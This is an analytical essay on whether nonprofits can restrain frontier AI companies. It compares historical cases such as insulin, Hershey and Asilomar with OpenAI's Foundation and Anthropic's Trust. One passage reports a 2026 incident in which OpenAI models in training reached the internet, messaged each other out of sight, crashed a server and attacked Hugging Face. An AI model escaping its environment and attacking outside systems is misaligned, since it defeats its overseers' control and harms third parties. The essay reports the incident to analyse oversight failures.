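The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, now the March of Dimes, influenced polio research by funding it, largely from millions of small donations. It also paid for most of the 1954 trial of Jonas Salk's vaccine. Nearly two million children took part, and the trial cost more than $17 million, or over $211 million in 2026 money, according to AAI's *Polio Vaccine* (2026). Thomas Francis of the University of Michigan designed and led the trial, in which some children received the vaccine and others a placebo. The foundation did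 not judge the results itself.

When an interviewer asked who owned the patent on the polio vaccine, Salk said that the people did, and added, "Could you patent the sun?" The Los Angeles Times article *On Jonas Salk's 100th birthday, a celebration of his polio vaccine* (2014) objects that the vaccine, unlike the sun, was the work of a team of researchers. Lawyers had also doubted that anyone could patent the vaccine.

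Without a patent, the foundation could not inspect factories or refuse a licence as Toronto had done. Soon after the government approved the vaccine in April 1955, batches from one manufacturer, Cutter Laboratories, were found to contain live virus and paralysed some of the children who received them. Only the government could impose stricter rules on every manufacturer. Thompson (2014), in *A lasting legacy of science*, credits the Salk trial with preparing the way for federal oversight of how companies make and test drugs. The foundation had achieved its purpose of getting a vaccine, but it controlled only the work it funded.

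### The genome project's rules on publication

The Human Genome Project used its control to make its results freely available. Governments and a British charity, the Wellcome Trust, paid laboratories in several countries to sequence human DNA. In 1991 the two American agencies in charge told researchers to release data within six months, according to NHGRI (2003). The project's leaders agreed at a 1996 meeting in Bermuda that data should be released automatically and rapidly, and by early 1998 the funders required daily release.

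Historians trace this rule to biologists who studied a small worm. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) describes daily sharing as a practical way to catch errors and stop laboratories from duplicating work, as well as a matter of principle. Sharing became more important commercially in 1998, when the biologist Craig Venter started a company, Celera Genomics, to sequence the genome faster.

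The public project could not stop Celera from downloading its public data. But because the data were public, no company could be the sole owner of the sequence. Under pressure from the White House, the two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000. Celera's competition was also useful. California Healthline's *Human Genome Rivalry Stirs Among Public, Private Teams* quotes Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, who had no doubt that the world got the genome sooner because Venter had joined the race.

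An AI nonprofit could similarly weaken a company's monopoly by publishing its own models, but only if they were nearly as good as the company's. It would also lose control over how people used them. The genome project could accept that loss because a published DNA sequence did little harm by itself. Like CERN's openness, the example therefore supports publishing safety tests and scientific data, but not dangerous model weights.

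### Asilomar and the limits of a funder's rules

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was preparing to combine bacterial genes with those of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Other biologists worried because the bacterium that laboratories used for such work also lives in the human gut. Scientists voluntarily paused the research in 1974, and about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar in February 1975 to decide how to resume it.

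A session with lawyers, who described lawsuits and possible government control, made the scientists more determined to agree on rules themselves. Berg's committee spent the last night writing a statement that allowed most experiments with safeguards and ruled out some. Only four or five people voted against it, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). The next day, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

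Donald Fredrickson, who directed the NIH, writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the voluntary agreements were losing their influence over scientists by the spring of 1976. The NIH issued its own guidelines that June, and other federal agencies applied them to the research they funded. Companies that paid for their own experiments did not have to follow the guidelines. Members of Congress introduced 12 bills to regulate the research in 1977 and 1978, but scientists lobbied against them and none became law. Officials then asked existing regulators to extend the guidelines to companies where they could.

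The rules also needed revision within six months, as Fredrickson admits, but the new version took effect only in January 1979, and the NIH could change almost nothing in the meantime. The feared accidents had not happened by 1991, but the record is not enough to tell whether the precautions worked or the danger was never large.

Asilomar is a better precedent for AI research at universities than for frontier AI. The scientists at Asilomar needed NIH grants, so the NIH could attach conditions to that funding. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't need such grants.

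### Companies that belong to foundations

An industrial foundation is a nonprofit that owns a controlling stake in a business, usually because the founder gave it the shares. Its charter often makes keeping the company its main duty. *Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared Danish companies with different kinds of owners. Those owned by foundations changed owners and managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer.

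Selection may explain some of this, because a founder is more likely to leave a foundation a sound company than a failing one. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023) reviews research from several countries and concludes that foundation ownership is financially sustainable but depends on good governance, which "cannot be taken for granted".

A foundation can own a company for a century without restraining what it sells. *Is It Really About Purpose?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025), by the legal scholars Eldar and Orberg, discusses OpenAI alongside Novo Nordisk, Ikea and Carlsberg and distinguishes two models of nonprofit control. In the first, a nonprofit owns a business mainly for the income. The business operates much like any other, and the profits go to charity. In the second, a nonprofit owns a business because its work serves the nonprofit's mission.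 People who want a nonprofit to make AI safe need the second model, but Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg, two of the best-known successes, follow the first.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation has real power over the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk, holding 77 per cent of the votes with about 28 per cent of the capital. In 2025 the company was losing ground to Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs, and the foundation wanted a more thorough change of the board than the directors did. The chair and the independent directors stepped down. That November, over some investors' protests, the foundation installed its own chairman, Lars Rebien Sørensen, as chair of the company too (BNN Bloomberg's *Novo Nordisk shareholders approve new board chair* (2025)). Sørensen told investors that this was not how the foundation wanted to govern in the long run, according to BioSpace's *Novo Foundation Replaces Pharma's Board,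 Revealing Deep Divisions Over Leadership*.

The foundation used its votes because it thought the company was responding too slowly to falling sales. This is good evidence that a nonprofit can dismiss a board, but not that it would do so to delay a profitable product.

### The Hershey sale of 2002

The Hershey Trust controls the American chocolate company Hershey and uses its income to run a free school for children from poor families. In July 2002 the trustees announced that they would sell their controlling stake, because too much of the school's money depended on one company. Hershey's share price rose from $62.50 to $78.30, and the chewing gum maker Wrigley offered $12.5 billion.

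Pennsylvania's attorney general, whose duties include supervising charities, was running for governor. He asked a court to block the sale, arguing that it would harm the local community, and won a temporary order. The trustees abandoned the sale, and the share price fell to $65. Sitkoff and Klick (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, used these price movements to estimate that his intervention cost shareholders about $2.7 billion in total. The trust itself lost roughly $850 million of that, according to Harvard Law School's *When Sweet Charity Became Bittersweet*.

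These estimates assume that share prices measure what was at stake, so they leave out the jobs and local ties that the attorney general said he was protecting. But the trust's purpose was to support the school, not to protect those jobs and ties, and by these estimates the school lost money. A judge later ordered the trustees to notify the attorney general before any future attempt to sell the stake (Convenience Store News' *Judge Blasts Hershey Trust Board*).

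HistPhil (2025), a blog on the history of philanthropy, calls Hershey a clear precedent for the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Hershey's trust still has about 80 per cent of the company's votes. Nothing obliges it to keep them, but each generation of trustees has chosen to. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*, some observers prefer the comparison with Novo Nordisk. Both comparisons are accurate about who holds the votes, but chocolate and medicines already had safety regulators, so neither foundation had to decide whether its company's product was too dangerous to release.

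### When nonprofit control lasted

Nonprofits kept control longest when four conditions held, and frontier AI meets them only in part.

| Condition | What happened in the earlier cases | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An enforceable right | Toronto could refuse a licence, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation could outvote the board. The polio charity had no such power over manufacturers | A nonprofit can own model weights or voting shares, but neither stops a rival from training its own model |
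| Modest need for outside capital | Lilly paid for mass production of insulin, and foundation-owned companies borrow little | Mostly absent. Developers raise tens of billions of dollars |
| Production that others can do | Companies made insulin while Toronto inspected and tested it | Partly present. Another company can run a finished model, but research and sales compete for the same chips |
| An outside enforcer | Courts, antitrust officials and an attorney general all intervened | Partly present. Attorneys general supervise charities, but few have experience of AI |

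Insulin is the most favourable case for nonprofit control of frontier AI, because the University of Toronto restrained an industry and did not just collect its profits. The usual account of the case is accurate for about twenty years. The university succeeded mainly because its patent was broad enough that every North American manufacturer needed a licence, and because it could test the quality of each batch.

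AI has no equivalent of that patent, since several companies can build frontier models independently. A nonprofit that owns one of these companies is like the owner of a single insulin factory in 1923, who could make insulin carefully but had no power over the other factories. Testing a model for dangers is also much harder than measuring the strength of a batch of insulin.

Two further differences make it harder for the nonprofit to keep control even of its own company. First, the $30 billion that OpenAI was seeking in 2026 is about 140 times the cost of the whole polio trial in today's money, and large funders can demand power in return, as Musk did. Second, Toronto's basic patents were useful until they expired, whereas a frontier model can lose most of its value within months, so its owner has to keep raising money. Novo Nordisk avoids this problem because its sales pay for its research.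 An AI company that became steadily profitable might avoid it too, provided the nonprofit still had control by then.

Lilly's dispute with Toronto suggests that a nonprofit licensing an AI model to a company should first secure the rights, in every country, to whatever the company builds from it. Toronto did not secure the American rights, and it recovered its position partly because Lilly cared about its reputation. A company with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake might be less willing to give way.

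The insulin case is a better argument for a nonprofit that tests and certifies every company's models than for one that owns a laboratory. Toronto's power to test and certify came from a patent. An AI nonprofit would have to get that power from the state, through a law requiring companies to obtain its approval, much like the independent testing that Anthropic has proposed. The government would also have to watch the nonprofit, as it eventually watched WARF.

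An outside enforcer can have other loyalties too. The attorney general in the Hershey case was running for election, and the voters included people who lived near the factory. An official supervising an AI nonprofit might be just as reluctant to enforce its safety purpose if doing so would reduce employment or tax revenue in the state.

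## What nonprofit control of AI companies has shown so far

OpenAI and Anthropic have each given some power over the company to people who are supposed to put the public ahead of shareholders. At OpenAI they are the directors of a charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and at Anthropic they are trustees who choose most of the company's directors. Both arrangements are recent, but they are the only direct evidence of whether a nonprofit can restrain a company that builds frontier AI.

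### Why OpenAI's nonprofit created a company

OpenAI's original safeguard was the board's veto over dangerous releases, which Altman planned in November 2015. He emailed Musk that researchers' employment contracts would mention it, and that the two of them and Sutskever would sit on the board and elect two outsiders. Musk replied that an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it would probably be better. OpenAI (2024) published these emails to answer Musk's lawsuit, so the selection favours OpenAI's side.

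The veto would have required little sacrifice in 2015, when OpenAI had nothing to release, but computing soon became expensive. In July 2017 Sutskever sent Musk a plan to go from 600 specialised chips to 5,000, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year. Spending would then have to grow exponentially, although according to the plan, less than $10 billion of hardware could be enough to build AGI. Hardly anyone could give away $10 billion, though a rich donor could easily pay for the 5,000 chips.

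Nine days later Brockman sketched a three-stage path for OpenAI. It would be a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company from 2018, and eventually a "government project", which he marked "when: ??". At least one founder therefore expected the government to become involved at some point, as it had with the atomic bomb.

Hiring was a difficulty as well as capital. The Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett points out that a nonprofit can't pay its staff in shares (Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025)), and OpenAI was competing for researchers with companies that could.

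In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm inside the nonprofit, and Microsoft invested that year. The nonprofit managed the company and would receive all profits above a cap on investors' returns, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a group of lawyers and campaigners who opposed OpenAI's later changes. The statement also says that the nonprofit alone would govern any AGI and that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI. At least at first, the nonprofit avoided the mistake the University of Toronto made with insulin, when it neglected to secure the American rights to Eli Lilly's improvements.

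### Altman's dismissal and return

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four days later he was set to return, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) attributes the reversal to a staff revolt and pressure from investors.

An independent review found that OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman because they no longer trusted him, not because of concerns about AI safety. The episode is sometimes described as a board trying to stop dangerous AI and losing to commercial interests, which is probably wrong. What happened is still in dispute, and two of the former directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, testified about it in court in 2026. Because the board was not trying to block a model, the episode provides little direct evidence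 about a veto over releases, but it does provide some about the power to dismiss a chief executive, which most forms of control depend on.

The board had the legal power to fire Altman. The firing took effect, and no court overturned it. The directors gave way because other people could take away what OpenAI needed to function. Most of the staff threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft. Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, so the staff could expect to find money and computers there. Many of them also had a financial interest in OpenAI's success, because the for-profit arm could pay them partly in equity.

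The directors could have let the employees leave rather than give in. That might have been consistent with a mission to benefit humanity, which doesn't require OpenAI to survive. But the same people would then have built much the same AI at Microsoft, which no nonprofit controls, and the board would have lost its influence over the technology.

OpenAI's board dismissed a popular leader suddenly and gave the public little explanation, so this one episode does not show that staff and investors will reverse any decision they dislike. Employees would have far less reason to leave if a board delayed a model by a month and published its reasons. But a board that expects to make unpopular decisions needs support inside the company first, and OpenAI's board did not have enough.

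### The agreement of October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control and have a new public benefit corporation run the business. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would fund work in fields such as health care and education.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in control. Jennings represents the beneficiaries of charities registered in Delaware, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In October 2025 both officials agreed not to object to a revised plan, and the terms appear in a memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025).

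| Power | Who has held it at OpenAI since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Appointing the company's directors | The Foundation alone, through special "Class N" shares |
| Removing them | The Foundation, or two-thirds of the shareholders' votes |
| Halting a release | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, as well as the company's managers |
| Changing the mission or selling the company | The company, but only with the Foundation's written approval |
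| Directing the daily work | The company's managers |
| Receiving the profits | Shareholders, including the Foundation with 26 per cent |

The special shares are separate from the 26 per cent stake. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, and her co-author Orson Aguilar point out that the Foundation could sell the whole stake and still choose the board. But selling would make it easier for the other shareholders to remove directors. If every ordinary share carries one vote, those shareholders have 74 per cent of the votes, and about nine in ten of their votes would be needed to reach the two-thirds of the total required to remove a director. If the Foundation sold its whole stake, two in three would be enough. Even then, the shareholders could remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, and the Foundation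 would choose the replacements.

The agreement's strictest terms concern safety. When the company's directors decide on safety and security, they must consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's safety committee can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, can't sit on the company's board but may attend all board meetings.

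Bonta must receive at least 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company or the loss of the Foundation's sole right to appoint the company's directors. This gives him time to object, though he would probably have to go to court to stop the change. The Foundation's directors decide whether to give up the special shares, so, like the trustees who control Hershey, they keep control for as long as they want it.

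Not For Private Gain considers the result much better than the 2024 proposal but worse than the previous structure. The nonprofit no longer manages the business, has lost its claim to profits above the cap, and has no special right to govern AGI. Microsoft's rights now extend to AGI. OpenAI therefore gave up the protection that Toronto had lacked, in a restructuring that prepared it to sell shares to the public.

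The Foundation also received a warrant for more shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could make the Foundation favour speed when caution would be better. The warrant would pay for charitable work, but its value depends on fast growth, and the Foundation's board also oversees the committee that can delay a model.

### Musk's lawsuit

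Musk sued in 2024 to enforce OpenAI's original nonprofit purpose, claiming that Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust and enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reports that Musk wanted $150 billion in damages to go to a charitable trust and Altman removed from the board, and that he asked the court to undo the for-profit structure.

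OpenAI replied that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, and that Musk sued because he couldn't have control himself. The emails support part of this, since in September 2017 Musk registered a public benefit corporation as a possible new home for OpenAI. But someone can agree that a charity needs a company and still object to how much control the charity later gives away.

The dismissal in May 2026 left that question open because it was based on Musk missing the three-year deadline for suing. His lawyer reserved the right to appeal, but the judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because whether he had sued in time was a question of fact.

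No court has therefore decided whether the founders' early promises created a charitable trust, or whether the for-profit company broke it. Donors to a future AI nonprofit can't count on informal assurances to bind it, and would be wise to put their conditions in a contract. The attorneys general have so far had much more effect, because they negotiated binding terms without having to prove that anyone had broken a promise.

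### How OpenAI's nonprofit has used its powers

The trial produced the best evidence that the safety committee's veto is real. Kolter testified that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay" of models, and that its requests for more data had delayed others. He said nobody had resisted. Outsiders can't judge how much the delays hurt the company without knowing which models were affected or for how long. The lack of resistance could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has never asked for anything they strongly opposed.

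The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 was a harder test. Not For Private Gain (2026) pieced together the sequence from OpenAI's disclosures and press reports:

- In May, models in training found a way to reach the internet, and an OpenAI team noticed AI agents exchanging messages on an improvised board.
- On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a test of the models' hacking abilities but advised that stopping it "was not required".
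- On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI fixed it and resumed the tests three days later.
- The agents got out again and attacked Hugging Face over a weekend. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

OpenAI has not said whether the safety committee knew about the earlier warnings. The committee oversees the development of models as well as their release, so it may have had the authority to stop the tests, but the documents that define its authority are not public. Even if it had that authority, it could act only on what people inside the company told it.

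The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them supervise the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization", even though the nonprofit can halt the company's releases. Stokel-Walker explains that OpenAI's written rules leave the final decision on a model's safety to Altman or a deputy. By September 2026, the company had not revised those rules to mention the committee's power.

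The two boards also share most of their members. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors sit on the company's board, so they would be voting on their own removal if the Foundation tried to dismiss the company's directors. The other two are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the Foundation's board on 9 September 2026. Christiano can observe the company's board but has no vote there.

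Some overlap is useful because directors who sit on both boards learn about problems early and are less likely to surprise the staff as the 2023 board did. But when the Foundation's board reviews a profitable product, nearly all of its directors also have a duty to the company that sells it. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit tax law, thinks the 2025 agreement gives better protection than the earlier proposals, but says of these directors that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits" (quoted by Stokel-Walker).

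The *OpenAI Report Card*, by campaigners who want stricter oversight, concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. Some of its criticism is unfair. It says the Foundation added Christiano at the last minute, but he joined about six weeks before the deadline. It also says OpenAI removed safety from its mission in the restructuring, but Not For Private Gain, which is at least as critical of the company, lists the mission as unchanged.

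The campaigners' evidence on conflicts of interest is more serious. About two months after the agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo own shares. The agreement requires yearly training for directors on their legal duties, but training does not remove these financial interests.

Supporters of the agreement can fairly say that one year is a short trial. Jennings emphasised that OpenAI had accepted a structure in which safety comes first, and Bartlett expected a "pretty active role" for the committee. Kolter's testimony supports that expectation for model releases, but there is little evidence so far that the committee is as active during their development, when the most serious known incident occurred.

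### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and was never a charity. In 2023 it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the Trust would elect a growing number of directors. By 2026 that number had reached four of seven.

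Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for investors, sets out five classes of stock:

| Class | Who holds it | What it gives them |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | A share of the profits and at most 49.9 per cent of general votes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1 per cent of general votes, enough to elect three directors |
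| T | The Trust | Power to elect and remove four directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | A share of the profits, but no votes except where the law requires them |

(Anthropic's Class N shares are almost the opposite of OpenAI's, which give the Foundation control of the board.)

The Trust's majority of four seats out of seven is less secure than it appears. One of the four is a "designated" director, according to TechCrunch's account as reported in 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). If the Trust nominates this director, or removes one without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can object and put the decision to an employee vote. Without the employees' support, the Trust can be sure of only three seats, the same number as the founders. Mowshowitz (2026) similarly concludes in *Anthropic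 Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

This gives Anthropic's staff a formal version of the power that OpenAI's staff used in 2023. It is probably an improvement, because employees can settle a dispute by voting instead of threatening to destroy the company. However, employees who own shares are not neutral, because they have a financial interest in the outcome.

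The Trust needs to fill its board seats promptly as well as choose good directors. In early October 2026 it had filled only three of its four seats, which left the board evenly divided between its appointees and the other directors. Under the rules then in force, the chief executive could break a tie, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

The founders' voting power has a reasonable defence. It prevents outside investors from taking control of the general vote and demanding faster profits, and each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders' special share also expires once fewer than three of them have remained in their joint company for 90 days. Until then, ordinary shareholders can't outvote the founders if the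 founders agree among themselves, and only the Trust can appoint directors to oppose them.

The trustees' independence is therefore important. The four serving in October 2026 included Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. None of the four sat on the company's board, a clear advantage over OpenAI's arrangement, but the founders helped choose the first trustees. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that another trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August 2026 to become an Anthropic executive. If trustees can move into senior jobs at the company, some may want to stay on good terms with its managers.

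The Trust also has less direct power over safety than OpenAI's Foundation has. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model. The trustees can advise managers or replace directors who make bad decisions, but the model may already have been released by the time they replace anyone. Anthropic's directors must also balance the public benefit against shareholders' interests even on safety questions, whereas OpenAI's directors can consider only the mission on such questions.

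The Trust's publicly known decisions have all been appointments, so nobody has seen what would happen if it dismissed directors the founders wanted to keep. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but describes it as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

### How the two companies meet the conditions for lasting control

Of the four conditions that helped nonprofits in medicine and industry keep control, OpenAI and Anthropic have mainly managed one, an enforceable right.

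| Condition | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| An enforceable right | Strong. The Foundation appoints every director and can halt releases | Moderate. The Trust appoints most directors, subject to one possible staff vote |
| Modest need for outside capital | No. It was seeking at least $30 billion in 2026 | No. It has about $131 billion in hand but has committed about $800 billion to compute |
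| Production that others can do | No. The Foundation depends on this one company's staff and computers | No. The Trust has no laboratory or product of its own |
| An outside enforcer | Two attorneys general | Mainly shareholders, since no official supervises the company as a charity |

Capital has changed both arrangements more than anything else. OpenAI's nonprofit shared its company with investors in 2019 and gave up the profit cap and its rights over AGI in 2025. Anthropic kept its Trust while raising $141 billion, and it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. That should make it less dependent on any single investor. But its compute commitments are about six times the cash it holds, so it has to keep growing or raise more money. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic is telling investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it automates AI research,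 and that it won't slow down alone. Trustees who wanted a long delay would be opposing the plan Anthropic used to sell its shares.

The AI cases differ most from insulin in who depends on whom. Eli Lilly needed Toronto's licence and scientific help, but OpenAI and Anthropic need nothing that their nonprofit overseers produce. The Foundation relies on OpenAI for information and technology, which the 2025 agreement requires the company to supply free of charge. Because the Foundation gets its information from the company it supervises, it is likely to hear about problems late.

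The Foundation could correct part of this cheaply by hiring a small technical team that answered to the safety committee and tested models itself. The Foundation's stake was worth nearly $200 billion in September 2026, and it planned to spend at least $1 billion on grants within a year. One per cent of that $1 billion, or $10 million a year, would be enough to pay for the team. The team would need access to the company's systems, and the agreement already entitles the Foundation to reasonable access. This would not solve the problem of 2023, when staff and Microsoft could leave the board with a company without staff, but a committee with its own evidence would find it easier to persuade employees that a delay was justified.

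OpenAI reportedly plans to list its shares in 2027 or sooner. New investors may ask for more say over the board, which the company can't grant without the Foundation's written approval. Nine of the eleven people who would make that decision are also directors of the company.
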